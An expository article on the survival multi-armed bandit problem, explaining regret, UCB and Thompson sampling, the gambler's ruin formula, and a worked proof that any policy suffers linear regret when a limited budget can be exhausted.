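# Why regret minimisation fails when a bandit agent can be ruined

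## Bandits, regret and a floor on cumulative reward

A multi-armed bandit is a model of repeated choice among options with unknown rewards. In each round, an agent picks one option and sees only the random reward it receives from that option. The agent's goal is a large total reward, so it must use some rounds to learn which option is good and the rest to benefit from what it has learned. Statisticians and computer scientists usually score the agent by its regret, the reward it loses by not knowing the best option from the start. Known policies keep regret small on every ordinary bandit problem. But minimising regret can fail when the agent starts with a limited budget, each reward adds to or subtracts from that budget, and play stops for good once it runs out.

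Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook *Bandit Algorithms* traces the problem to William R. Thompson, who wrote in 1933 about the cruelty of medical trials that keep allocating patients blindly while one drug is visibly doing better. The name came two decades later, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush were studying how mice learn which way to turn in a T-shaped maze. For their human subjects, they used a machine with two levers, each with its own unknown payoffs. It was called a "two-armed bandit" because a slot machine is a "one-armed bandit". Technology companies now use bandit algorithms to choose news stories, prices and adverts.

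### Arms, policies and regret

Each option is an arm, and choosing it once is a pull. Suppose there are K arms. Every pull of arm k yields an independent draw from a fixed distribution F_k with mean μ_k, and the agent knows neither. A policy is a rule that picks the next arm from the pulls and rewards seen so far, possibly with some randomness. The horizon T is the number of rounds. Write μ* for the mean of the best-paying arm and X_t for the reward in round t. An agent that knew all the means would pull the best-paying arm every time and expect Tμ*, so the regret of a policy is

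R_T = Tμ* − E[X_1 + X_2 + … + X_T].

Each pull of arm k adds, on average, the gap μ* − μ_k to the regret. Regret therefore also equals the sum, over the inferior arms, of each arm's gap times its expected number of pulls.

In a two-armed example, arm 1 gives +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, so its mean reward is 0.2. Arm 2 gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0. Over 100 rounds, an agent that knows these means always pulls arm 1 and expects a total of 20. Another agent pulls each arm once, then spends the remaining 98 rounds on the arm that gave more, tossing a coin if they tied. It settles on arm 2 if arm 1 lost and arm 2 won, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or if the arms tied and the coin chose arm 2, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The total probability of settling on the wrong arm is therefore 0.45. The agent pulls arm 2 an expected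 1 + 0.45 × 98 = 45.1 times, so its regret is 0.2 × 45.1 = 9.02 and its expected total reward is about 11 instead of 20.

This agent loses about 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09 per round whatever the horizon, so its regret grows in proportion to T. A good policy has sublinear regret, which means that R_T divided by T tends to zero as T grows. An agent following it still loses some reward because it doesn't know at first which arm is best, but its average reward approaches what an informed agent would get. Perotto, Vakili and colleagues (2021), in *Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined*, add that this should hold for any configuration of arms. Without that condition the aim would be trivial, because "always pull arm 1" has zero regret in the example above, even though it would lose 0.2 in every round if the labels were swapped.

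Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in a draft of *Bandit Algorithms*, note that minimising regret is equivalent to maximising expected reward, since regret is a constant minus the expected reward. They give two advantages of using regret. It stays the same if a fixed amount is added to every reward, which makes different problems easier to compare, and it can be read as the reward lost by not knowing the environment. They warn that this second reading holds only if the benchmark includes the best policy an informed agent could follow. In the ordinary model, that policy is to always pull the arm with the highest expected reward, so the usual benchmark includes it. With a floor on cumulative reward, the warning matters because the best policy may be a different one.

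### How small regret can be

Two growth rates recur in the literature, and they answer different questions.

The first concerns a fixed set of arms as the horizon grows, where the best achievable regret is of order log T. *Online Stochastic Linear Optimization under One-bit Feedback* (2015) summarises the history. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no policy can do better in the limit, and constructed rather involved policies that match the bound. Agrawal found simpler ones in 1995 that need only the average reward of each arm, and Auer and colleagues showed in 2002 that logarithmic regret is also possible at every finite horizon. *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* (2011) states the exploration requirement behind the lower bound. A policy that does well on all problems must pull each inferior arm at least about (log T)/D times, where D measures how easily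 rewards tell that arm apart from one good enough to be the best. Pulling the arm less often would slightly reduce regret on this problem but greatly increase it on a similar problem where that arm is the best.

The other rate, of order √T, is for the worst problem at a given horizon T. Lattimore and Szepesvári state that, for arms that pay 0 or 1, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least this order, and some policies achieve it. The hard problems are those where the gap between the arms is about 1/√T. This gap is too small to detect reliably in T rounds, so the agent pulls the wrong arm a constant fraction of the time. Each wrong pull adds about 1/√T to the regret, so the total is of order √T. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) points out that this is substantially more than the logarithmic rate, because the worst problem can change with T, whereas the logarithmic rate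 assumes a fixed problem.

Both rates are well below linear. Ignoring constants, at T = 10,000, √T is 100, or 0.01 per round, and ln T is about 9. At T = 1,000,000, they are 1,000 and about 14.

### UCB and Thompson sampling

UCB (upper confidence bound) is a family of optimistic policies. For each arm, the agent adds a bonus to the average reward so far, and the bonus is larger the less often it has pulled that arm. It then pulls the arm with the highest total. In UCB1, introduced by Auer and colleagues, the agent first pulls every arm once. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of pulls of that arm.

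Suppose that after 100 rounds one arm has averaged 0.6 over 80 pulls and another 0.5 over 20. Adding UCB1's exploration bonus gives 0.6 + 0.34 = 0.94 for the first arm and 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18 for the second, so the agent pulls the second arm despite its lower average. If that arm really is worse, further pulls shrink its bonus and the agent gradually returns to the first. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) notes that UCB1 has no separate exploration phase and needs no prior knowledge of the reward distributions, and that its expected regret is logarithmic at every horizon.

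Thompson sampling is named after William R. Thompson, who wrote the 1933 article. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the unknown mean of each arm and updates it by Bayes' rule after every reward. To choose an arm, it draws one value at random from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The probability that the agent pulls an arm therefore equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that the arm has the highest mean. If an arm has a one-in-ten chance of being best, the agent pulls it in one round out of ten, on average, until that estimate changes. Perotto and colleagues list Thompson sampling among the policies whose regret provably matches the logarithmic lower bound for arms with two possible rewards.

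Under either policy, an unlucky early pull adds only one gap to the regret. The agent learns a little from it, and the next round offers the same arms with the same reward distributions. Lattimore and Szepesvári state that in every bandit problem in their book, today's decisions do not affect the choices and rewards available tomorrow, an assumption that no longer holds when there is a floor on cumulative reward.

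### Adding the floor

The agent now starts with a budget B > 0. After each pull it adds the reward, which may be negative, to what it has:

B_t = B_{t−1} + X_t, with B_0 = B.

The agent is ruined if B_t reaches zero or less, at which point play stops and it can earn nothing more. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) allows any rewards between −1 and +1 and does not assume that B is large, so a few bad pulls may be enough to ruin the agent.

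The time of ruin, written τ, is the first round t at which B + X_1 + … + X_t ≤ 0, or infinity if this never happens. If an agent starts with B = 3 and its first five rewards are −1, +1, −1, −1, −1, its budget after each round is 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, so τ = 5. The probability of ruin is the probability that τ is finite, assuming no limit on the number of rounds.

Although the horizon is T, it is convenient to imagine endless play. Riou and colleagues observe that the chance of ruin before a finite horizon is generally very complicated, and that for large T the chance of ruin in endless play is a reasonable approximation to it. The approximation can be poor when an arm's mean is barely above zero and ruin may come very late, as one of the simulated policies below will show.

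Adding 0.1 to every reward doesn't change the gaps between arms, so it doesn't change ordinary regret. This invariance is usually one of regret's attractions, but not when the agent can be ruined, because the same shift can determine whether the agent goes broke.

### The gambler's ruin formula

The simplest case with a floor has only one arm and rewards of −1, 0 and +1. This is the gambler's ruin problem, which goes back to Huygens in 1657 and has an exact solution.

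Let the arm's reward be +1 with probability p, −1 with probability q > 0, and 0 with probability 1 − p − q. The budget B is a whole number. Since the budget never falls by more than one unit at a time, an agent that goes from B to 0 must pass through every whole number in between. Let ρ be the probability that the budget ever falls one unit below its current level. Because the rewards are independent and the arm does not change, ρ is the same at every level, whatever happened before. The probability of ruin from B is therefore ρ^B.

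To find ρ, look at the next pull. With probability q the budget drops at once. With probability 1 − p − q nothing happens and the chance is still ρ. With probability p the budget rises by one, and it must then fall by two, which has probability ρ². So

ρ = q + (1 − p − q)ρ + pρ²,

which rearranges to (ρ − 1)(pρ − q) = 0. Either ρ = 1 or ρ = q/p.

If p ≤ q, the ratio q/p is at least 1. A probability cannot exceed 1, so ρ = 1 and ruin is certain. If p > q, the mean reward is positive, and by the law of large numbers the cumulative reward climbs without limit in the long run. It must then have a lowest point. Were ρ equal to 1, the cumulative reward would sink below every level, however low, and there would be no lowest point. So ρ = q/p. Putting the two cases together:

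probability of ruin = min(1, (q/p)^B).

Riou and colleagues give this formula for rewards of −1, 0 and +1, and Perotto and colleagues give the version without zeros.

For arm 1 of the earlier example, p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, so q/p = 2/3. With B = 3, an agent that pulls only this arm, the better one, is still ruined with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 0.30. With a budget of 10, the probability falls below 2%. An agent that pulls only arm 2, the fair coin, is certain to be ruined eventually, whatever its budget. A reward of zero delays the outcome without changing its probability, so an arm with p = 0.3 and q = 0.2 also gives 8/27 when B = 3.

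Most of the risk of ruin comes early. With arm 1 and B = 3, ruin can occur in round 3 (three losses in a row, probability 0.064) and in every second round after that. Counting the paths gives a probability of ruin of about 0.17 by round 9, more than half of the eventual 0.30. An agent that survives the opening rounds has usually accumulated enough reward to absorb some later losses. A learning agent also knows least in the opening rounds and has the most reason to explore then.

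Perotto and colleagues tested how this affects the standard policies. They simulated ten arms paying +1 or −1, with winning probabilities evenly spaced from 0.45 to 0.55, a starting budget of 10 and a horizon of 5,000 rounds, and ran each policy 2,000 times. An agent that always pulled the best arm survived in 86% of runs, close to the formula's value of 1 − (0.45/0.55)^10, or 0.87. Thompson sampling survived in 36%, UCB1 in 25%, and an agent that chose an arm at random in every round in 12%. They attribute UCB1's low survival rate to its heavy exploration in the first rounds.

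They also conclude that naive policies, which are inferior in terms of ordinary regret, survive better than the theoretically optimal ones. Their results support this only loosely. The best naive policy, which pulls the arm with the highest average nine times in ten and a random arm otherwise, survived in 37% of runs. At this sample size, that is indistinguishable from Thompson sampling. The worst naive policy survived in 31% of runs, below Thompson sampling and two relatives of UCB. UCB1's low survival rate is much harder to attribute to chance, though it comes from a single configuration of arms.

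The endless-play definition also needs care when applied to the simulation. An agent that always pulled the weakest of the arms with a positive mean survived 5,000 rounds in 25% of runs, while the formula puts its chance of surviving forever at about 20%. Some of the agents that lasted 5,000 rounds would have gone broke later.

### What the model is meant to describe

Riou and colleagues give two motivating examples. The first is an investor who divides time among strategies of unknown quality and can no longer invest once the money is gone. The second is a clinical trial that compares several medicines on a sequence of patients, counting a cure as +1 and a failure as −1. The organisers fix a number B in advance and stop the trial if failures ever outnumber cures by B, to protect later patients from a treatment that does not work.

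Neither case fits perfectly. A real investor decides how much to stake, spreads money over several strategies at once, and can keep some in cash, whereas the agent in the model stakes everything on one arm per round, at a scale it does not control. Cash would be an arm that always pays zero, and the analysis of ruin excludes such arms because they make survival trivial. The investor in the model also does not borrow, draw an income or receive new funds.

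The clinical trial fits the model less well than the investor does. An investor's ruin is a disaster, but stopping a trial is a safety measure working as intended, and the patients go on to other treatments, so the value of what follows is not zero. The model also requires each outcome before the next choice, while many treatments take months to show an effect. It pools the results of all the drugs in one budget, so a bad drug can use up the budget and end the testing of a good one. Lattimore and Szepesvári remark that researchers have used clinical trials to motivate bandit problems for 80 years, but that they cannot point to a trial that has used a bandit algorithm.

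These objections leave the basic structure of the problem intact. The agent must learn by acting, and its losses can prevent it from acting again. The other assumptions are simplifications that make exact results possible.

### The open problem of 2019

The question entered the literature in Perotto, Bourgais and colleagues (2019), *Open Problem*, a four-page note for the Conference on Learning Theory. They named the model the survival multi-armed bandit and described the goal as a balance of exploration, exploitation and safety. (Ruin in their note means a negative budget, where later work stops play at zero. With whole-number rewards the difference amounts to one extra unit of starting budget.)

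The note poses three questions. The first is how to define regret meaningfully when the agent has two aims, to earn and to avoid ruin. The second is whether the problem can be reduced to one already solved, so that existing guarantees apply. The candidates were risk-averse bandits, where the agent favours less variable rewards but has no budget to lose, and budgeted bandits, where every pull uses up part of a budget that is never replenished. The third question is what strategy is optimal.

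The simulations described above came two years later, in a paper that considered only rewards of +1 and −1, proposed its own measure of regret and left theoretical analysis of the policies to future work. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama took up the general problem in 2022 and revised their treatment considerably for the journal version, *The Survival Bandit Problem* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2024). The first theorem in the 2022 version is a negative result on the first of the three questions. Under the usual definition of regret, the shortfall from the best policy for the given arms, for every policy there are arms on which regret grows in proportion to the horizon.

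## Proof that one wrong pull costs a fixed share of future reward

Riou and colleagues number this negative result Proposition 1 in the journal version. To state it exactly, write Rew_T(π) for the expected total reward of policy π over at most T rounds, with play stopping at ruin. The shortfall of π against another policy π′, per round of horizon, is

Reg(π‖π′) = lim sup (Rew_T(π′) − Rew_T(π)) / T as T → ∞.

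The theorem is that, whatever π is, some set of arms and some π′ make this quantity greater than zero.

The "lim sup" is the largest value that the ratio gets arbitrarily close to infinitely often as T grows. If it is positive, then for some fixed c > 0 the policy π falls short by more than cT at infinitely many horizons. The definition needs the lim sup because the agent may know T and act differently for each T, for instance by starting with arm 1 when T is even and with arm 2 when T is odd. The theorem covers all such agents, including those that also toss coins.

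The arms stay fixed while T grows, so the loss of order T should be compared with the logarithmic rate for ordinary bandits, not with the √T rate.

### One wrong pull, worked through

Two agents each start with a budget of 3 and choose between two arms that pay +1 or −1. Arm 1 pays +1 with probability 0.6 and arm 2 with probability 0.4, so their mean rewards are 0.2 and −0.2. The first agent pulls arm 1 in every round. The second pulls arm 2 once, then learns for certain that arm 1 is better and pulls it from then on.

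By the gambler's ruin formula, an agent with budget b that pulls only arm 1 survives with probability 1 − (2/3)^b. That is 0.556 for b = 2, 0.704 for b = 3 and 0.802 for b = 4. So the agent that starts correctly survives with probability 0.704. The agent that starts with arm 2 moves up to a budget of 4 with probability 0.4 and down to 2 with probability 0.6, which gives it a survival probability of

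0.4 × 0.802 + 0.6 × 0.556 = 0.654.

One pull has lowered the chance of survival by 0.049. A surviving agent earns 0.2 per round on average, or 200,000 units over a million rounds, so the lost survival is worth about 9,900 units. In an ordinary bandit the same mistake with the same arms costs 0.4 units. (These figures come from the formula, not from a simulation. Terms that do not grow with T add less than half a unit.)

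Expected total reward falls from about 140,700 to 130,900, or 7%. At ten million rounds it also falls by 7%.

Suppose that each round has a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and that arm 1 wins if the number is below 0.6 and arm 2 wins if it is below 0.4. The choice of first arm then matters only when the first number falls between 0.4 and 0.6, which happens one time in five. In that case, an agent that chose arm 2 has a budget of 2 instead of 4, and its chance of survival is 0.556 instead of 0.802. Choosing arm 2 first therefore lowers the overall chance of survival by a fifth of that difference, or 0.049.

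The average loss of 9,900 units comes from a small number of very large losses. Out of 10,000 agents that make this mistake, about 490 go broke that would otherwise have survived, and each of those forgoes about 200,000 units. Nearly all the others finish within two units of where they would have been.

### The cost in closed form

The same calculation works for any two arms of this kind. Let arm 1 win with probability p_1, where 1/2 < p_1 < 1, and arm 2 with a lower probability p_2. An agent that starts with a whole-number budget B and pulls only arm 1 survives with probability 1 − Δ^B, where Δ = (1 − p_1)/p_1.

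An agent that pulls arm 2 once and arm 1 thereafter survives with probability

p_2 (1 − Δ^(B+1)) + (1 − p_2)(1 − Δ^(B−1)).

If p_1 replaces p_2 in this expression, it describes an agent that pulls arm 1 first and then goes on pulling it, so it must equal 1 − Δ^B. Subtracting one version from the other leaves

fall in survival probability = (p_1 − p_2) Δ^(B−1) (1 − Δ²).

The factor p_1 − p_2 is the chance that the choice of arm turns a win into a loss. The rest, Δ^(B−1) − Δ^(B+1), is the survival probability that an agent loses by having B − 1 instead of B + 1. Since a surviving agent earns 2p_1 − 1 per round, the lost reward is

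(2p_1 − 1)(p_1 − p_2) Δ^(B−1) (1 − Δ²) T,

plus terms that become negligible relative to T. The 2022 version of the paper by Riou and colleagues gives the same constant in a different arrangement, (2p_1 − 1)² Δ^(B−1) (1 − p_2/p_1)/p_1.

The effect of several wrong pulls is easier to calculate through the probability of ruin. If the agent pulls only arm 1 afterwards, one pull of arm 2 multiplies the probability of eventual ruin by p_2Δ + (1 − p_2)/Δ. In the example this factor is 7/6, which raises the probability from 0.296 to 0.346. Each further wrong pull multiplies it by the same factor, as long as the agent cannot run out of budget before the last wrong pull. Three wrong pulls at the start, with B = 3, raise the probability of ruin to 0.471 and reduce expected reward by about 34,800 units over a million rounds.

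UCB1 begins by pulling every arm once. With two arms and a budget of 3, the agent cannot be ruined during these first two pulls, so it always incurs the factor of 7/6, regardless of their order. Even if UCB1 played perfectly from round 3 onwards, it would lose about 9,900 units in the example, whichever arm was the good one.

### From one pull to every policy

The example shows that a wrong first pull loses a lot of reward. Riou and colleagues prove that no policy can avoid the risk of one. Their proof uses only arms that pay +1 or −1, although their theorem allows any rewards between −1 and +1. This restriction makes the result stronger, since the simplest arms are enough to make any policy fail.

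For each horizon T, the agent's policy gives each of the K arms some probability of being pulled first, before the agent has seen any reward. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one arm has a probability of at most 1/K. This arm may differ between horizons, but there are only K arms and infinitely many horizons, so some arm has a probability of at most 1/K at infinitely many horizons. We number the arms so that this is arm 1.

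We now choose the reward distributions so that arm 1 is the best. Let arm 1 win with probability p_1, between 1/2 and 1, and let every other arm win less often. Let p_2 be the highest winning probability among the other arms. These distributions are fixed and don't react to the agent, but the policy is badly suited to them.

The policy to compare with is "always pull arm 1". In every round that it reaches, it earns 2p_1 − 1 on average, so its expected total is 2p_1 − 1 times the expected number of rounds played. As T grows, the fraction of rounds that it reaches tends to its survival probability. Its expected total is therefore

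(2p_1 − 1)(1 − Δ^B) T + o(T),

where o(T) stands for anything that becomes negligible relative to T.

The reward of round t counts if ruin has not happened before that round, which means τ ≥ t. Riou and colleagues make a small slip here and print τ ≥ t − 1, in both the earlier and journal versions, which would give the agent a reward for one extra round after its ruin. They also write the total as a sum that stops at the time of ruin, which is clearly what they intend. The extra reward changes a policy's expected total by at most one unit, so it does not affect terms of order T.

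Next comes a generous assumption in favour of the policy under test. From round 2 onwards, let it pull arm 1 every time, whatever it would really have done. This can only help. Use the device of one random number per round again, so that any number that makes another arm win also makes arm 1 win. After every round, the agent that pulls arm 1 then has at least as large a budget as it would have had under its own policy. It cannot go broke earlier, and it cannot finish with less. (The appendix makes this replacement without comment. It depends on there being only two possible rewards, because then the best-paying arm is also the safest arm, which stops being true once an arm may also pay zero.)

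Only round 1 is left. Let q be the probability that its reward is +1. Since the agent starts with arm 1 with probability at most 1/K,

q ≤ p_1/K + (1 − 1/K) p_2 < p_1.

With perfect play afterwards, the agent survives with probability q(1 − Δ^(B+1)) + (1 − q)(1 − Δ^(B−1)). This rises steadily with q and reaches 1 − Δ^B only at q = p_1. It therefore falls short of the other policy's survival probability by at least

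δ = (1 − 1/K)(p_1 − p_2) Δ^(B−1) (1 − Δ²).

The paper's proof requires only some positive δ. Its explicit value is the loss from one wrong pull, found earlier, times 1 − 1/K, the least possible chance of starting on a wrong arm. Multiplying δ by (2p_1 − 1)T gives the lost reward. The same δ applies at infinitely many horizons T, so the shortfall per round is at least (2p_1 − 1)δ > 0, which proves the theorem.

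The appendix assumes B > 2, but the argument also works for smaller budgets. With B = 1, a first loss ends play, and the formula correctly gives the chance of surviving from a budget of zero as 1 − Δ^0 = 0. A budget that is not a whole number can be rounded up, because each reward changes the budget by a full unit. An agent with 2.5 units therefore goes broke at the same moment as one with 3.

The proof is also more general than the theorem. It doesn't depend on special values of p_1 and p_2, so it applies to any collection of such arms with a single best one, provided the best arm has a positive mean and sometimes loses. For each such collection, the policy fails under some labelling of the arms. An agent that picks its first arm uniformly at random has linear loss under every labelling.

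Suppose that the agent in the two-arm example starts with arm 1 with probability x. Over a million rounds, its expected loss from a wrong first pull is (1 − x) × 9,900 units if arm 1 is the good one, and x × 9,900 if arm 2 is. These two losses always add up to 9,900. Tossing a coin makes them equal, and always starting with the same arm makes one zero and the other 9,900. This is why Riou and colleagues look for Pareto-optimal policies rather than a policy that is best everywhere.

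### Why better learning does not help

No algorithm can make up the loss from a wrong first pull. The proof shows this by letting the agent know everything from round 2, which no learning algorithm can improve on. The loss remains because the agent lacks budget after the wrong pull, and information about the arms does not replace it.

A surviving agent also cannot make up the difference by earning faster, because it already pulls the highest-reward arm in every round, as does the policy it is compared with. An agent in an ordinary bandit never recovers the 0.4 units it loses to a wrong first pull either, but its loss stays at 0.4. When the agent can be ruined, the loss also includes a share of everything it might have earned later.

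Knowing the horizon T does not help the agent in this proof either, because the proof assumes the agent already knows the best arm and so gains nothing from exploring. Riou and colleagues point out that knowing T does have real value in this problem. Once the budget exceeds the number of rounds remaining, ruin is impossible even if every later pull loses a full unit, so an agent that knows T can tell when it is safe to explore freely.

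A more reasonable objection is that the comparison is unfair, because the agent competes with a policy that starts on the right arm by luck. Ordinary regret makes an equally unfair comparison, but good policies still do well by this measure because the reward they lose by not knowing the best arm grows more slowly than T. The theorem shows that this guarantee fails when the agent can be ruined. An agent that doesn't know which arm is best must still choose one, and with a small budget that choice affects all of its future reward.

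Most of the ruin that standard policies suffer, however, comes after the first pull of each arm. With the ten arms that Perotto and colleagues simulated, pulling each arm once and then only the best would lower the chance of survival from about 87% to 84%, according to the formula. UCB1 survived in only 25% of their runs. Nearly all of the difference must come from the inferior arms that it kept pulling after the first ten rounds, and the proof of the theorem ignores those later pulls. The theorem gives a minimum loss for all policies, but a particular policy can lose many times more.

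### What the argument needs

The budget B must stay fixed while the horizon T grows. The loss from a wrong pull contains the factor Δ^(B−1), and if B increased with T, this factor would shrink and could cancel the growth in T. If B > T, no sequence of rewards can exhaust the budget, and the problem is an ordinary bandit. Riou and colleagues defend the fixed budget with their two applications. An investor hopes to end with far more than the starting capital, and the organisers of a clinical trial want far fewer patients harmed than treated. In both cases B should be small compared with T, but that doesn't show that B must stay constant as T grows. The organisers of a trial ten times as large might well tolerate a somewhat larger B.

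The best arm must also be able to lose. If p_1 = 1, then Δ = 0, and a single wrong pull does no lasting harm to an agent with a budget of 2 or more. The theorem requires only that some of the problems the agent might face, not all of them, lack a loss-free arm. It doesn't apply to an agent that is guaranteed at least one arm that never loses and has enough budget to find it.

There must be at least two arms, because with only one the agent cannot choose wrongly. If K = 1, then 1 − 1/K = 0, and so δ = 0.

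The best arm must also have a positive mean, which the paper ensures by assuming that some arm offers a chance of survival. If every arm has a mean reward of zero or less, no policy can expect to earn more than zero, and none can lose more than B (for rewards of +1 and −1 and a whole-number budget). The regret of any policy is then at most B, however long the horizon.

Finally, the agent must not be able to rule out any arm as the best in advance. The proof takes the arm that the policy is least likely to pull first and makes it the best one, and this step fails if the agent has reliable information that this arm is not the best. A trial organiser with good evidence from earlier studies is therefore in a better position than the agent in the theorem. If the evidence is weak enough that any arm could still be the best, the proof still holds, although an agent that trusted the evidence might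 consider the case used in the proof unlikely.

### How large a linear loss is

"Linear" describes how the loss grows, not how large it is at any particular horizon. The table applies the formula to the arms with winning probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

| Budget B | Probability of ruin, arm 1 only | Probability of ruin, arm 2 first | Reward lost over 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.778 | 22,200 |
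| 3 | 0.296 | 0.346 | 9,900 |
| 5 | 0.132 | 0.154 | 4,400 |
| 10 | 0.0173 | 0.0202 | 580 |
| 20 | 0.00030 | 0.00035 | 10 |
| 40 | 0.00000009 | 0.00000011 | 0.003 |

Each extra unit of budget cuts the loss by a third. With B = 20, the loss is still proportional to T: about 10 units at one million rounds, 100 at ten million and 1,000 at a hundred million. Few people would reject a policy for losing 10 units out of the 200,000 expected over one million rounds. With B = 40, the linear term is smaller than the 0.4 units that the same mistake loses in an ordinary bandit.

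It is also small next to the ordinary cost of learning. For these two arms, the logarithmic lower bound for ordinary bandits requires about 170 pulls of arm 2 at T = 1,000,000, for a regret of about 68 units. With B = 20, the linear cost of one wrong first pull overtakes that figure only at about 8 million rounds. (Both rates are asymptotic, so the crossing point is approximate.)

The loss stays this small only if the best arm wins comfortably more often than it loses. If arm 1 wins only 53% of the time and everything else stays the same, with B = 20, one wrong pull loses about 170 units over a million rounds instead of 10, even though the best arm now pays less than a third as much per round. The largest loss for any pair of arms at this budget is about 710 units, which occurs when arm 1 wins 52.6% of the time and arm 2 always loses. Doubling the budget to 40 reduces this largest loss only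 by a factor of about four, but it reduces the loss for the arms in the table by a factor of more than 3,000. An agent that does not know its arms therefore cannot be sure that a budget of 20 makes the problem harmless.

The small constants also apply to only a single wrong pull. With B = 20 and the arms in the table, ten pulls of arm 2 at the start multiply the probability of ruin by (7/6)^10, or about 4.7, and the extra risk reduces expected reward by about 220 units over a million rounds. If the agent makes the same ten pulls after its budget has reached 40, the extra risk reduces expected reward by less than 0.1 units, on top of the 4 units that ten such pulls lose in any bandit.

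## Surviving and earning as separate aims

A wrong pull is expensive while the budget is small and cheap once it is large. An agent therefore has to look after both its chance of staying in play and the reward it collects if it does. Riou and colleagues separate the two by writing the expected reward of a policy as an approximate product:

expected reward ≈ (probability of survival) × (expected reward of the same policy with no floor).

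### Deriving the product

The derivation begins by separating the runs in which the agent is still in play after round T from those in which it has gone broke:

Rew_T(π) = P(τ > T) · E[X_1 + … + X_T | τ > T] + P(τ ≤ T) · E[X_1 + … + X_τ | τ ≤ T].

This equation is exact. An agent that goes broke has lost its whole budget, so with rewards of −1, 0 and +1 and a whole-number budget, the last expectation is −B. With other rewards between −1 and +1, it lies between −B − 1 and −B. Either way, it doesn't grow with T, and for long horizons only the first term matters.

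Two approximations turn the first term into the product. The first replaces P(τ > T), the chance of lasting T rounds, with P(τ = ∞), the chance of lasting forever. The second replaces the expected reward of the survivors with the policy's expected reward in an ordinary bandit without ruin. Riou and colleagues justify the second step by considering round √T. Rewards before that round total at most √T, which is negligible relative to T. An agent still in play by then has usually built up a budget of order √T, so its later risk of ruin is tiny and the floor hardly affects what it earns. They describe the derivation as informal, and none of their theorems depends on it.

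### Policies for which the product is wrong

The first approximation always holds in the limit for an anytime policy, one that does not use T. As T grows, the chance that such a policy lasts T rounds falls towards the chance that it lasts for ever.

It can fail for a policy that knows T. Take the two arms of the previous section, which win with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and a budget of 3. Suppose an agent pulls arm 1 until its budget exceeds the number of rounds left, which happens about five sixths of the way through, and then pulls arm 2 for ever. After the switch it cannot go broke before round T, and the policy earns about 0.094T on average. But in endless play arm 2 is certain to ruin the agent, so its probability of survival and the product are both zero. Riou and colleagues exclude such policies by assuming that the policy is "not too stupid".

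The second approximation can fail even for sensible policies. Suppose the agent pulls each arm once, then commits to the one that gave more, tossing a coin if they tied. With no floor, it settles on arm 1 with probability 0.6 and earns an average of 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04 per round. With a floor and a budget of 3, it survives with probability 0.40. Multiplying these two figures gives 0.016 per round, but the true figure is 0.08, five times as much, because every agent that commits to arm 2 eventually goes broke, so all the survivors are on arm 1 and earn 0.2 per round.

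This error disappears for policies with sublinear ordinary regret. Imagine T rounds with no floor, and let L be the sum of the gaps over all the pulls in one run. L is never negative, and its average over all runs is the ordinary regret. Even if the survivors accounted for all of L, their average could not exceed the regret divided by the probability of survival. So if regret is sublinear and the probability of survival does not shrink to zero, the survivors also lose only a sublinear amount. They have had better luck than average too, but that adds at most a term of order √T. For these policies,

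Rew_T(π) = P(τ > T) μ* T + o(T).

UCB and Thompson sampling both belong to this group. To first order, policies in this group differ only in how often they survive.

### The safest arm and the best-paying arm

If every pull wins or loses one unit, the best-paying arm is also the safest, because the mean 2p − 1 and the ratio p/(1 − p) both increase with the winning probability p.

Once a reward of zero is possible, the safest arm and the best-paying arm can differ. The safest arm has the highest ratio P(+1)/P(−1), since the gambler's ruin formula depends only on that ratio. The best-paying arm has the highest difference P(+1) − P(−1), which is the mean reward. Let m be the chance that an arm's reward is not zero, and w the share of those non-zero rewards that are wins. The ratio is w/(1 − w), which does not depend on m, while the mean is m(2w − 1). An arm whose reward is rarely non-zero, but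 is usually +1 when it is, is therefore very safe and pays little.

Riou and colleagues use three arms with this conflict in their simulations, with a starting budget of 9.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(−1), P(0), P(+1) | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.85, 0.1 | 0.6, 0, 0.4 |
| P(+1)/P(−1) | 1.25 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Mean reward | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| Probability of ruin if pulled for ever, B = 9 | 0.8^9 ≈ 0.134 | 0.5^9 ≈ 0.002 | 1 |
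| Long-run reward per round, allowing for ruin | 0.087 | 0.050 | 0 |

Arm 1 has the highest mean reward, and arm 2 is the least likely to ruin the agent. The last row multiplies the mean by the probability of survival. An agent that must commit to one arm should take arm 1, even though it is nearly 70 times as likely to be ruined as with arm 2. That choice depends on the budget. With B = 2, arm 2 is slightly better, earning 0.0375 per round when played alone, compared with 0.036 for arm 1.

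### What an agent that knows the arms should do

An informed agent need not keep to one arm. It can pull arm 2 while its budget is small and arm 1 once its budget is large. Its long-run reward then approaches

(1 − 0.5^9) × 0.1 ≈ 0.0998 per round,

which is 15% more than from arm 1 alone and twice as much as from arm 2 alone.

No policy can do better than this. A surviving agent cannot average more than 0.1 per round in the long run, and no mixture of arms is safer than arm 2. An agent with budget b that pulls only arm 2 from now on goes broke with probability 0.5^b. One pull of arm 2 leaves the expected value of 0.5^b unchanged, since 0.05 × 2 + 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1. By the same calculation, a pull of arm 1 multiplies it by 1.15 and a pull of arm 3 by 1.4. No pull lowers this expected value, so no policy can bring the probability of ruin below its starting value of 0.5^9.

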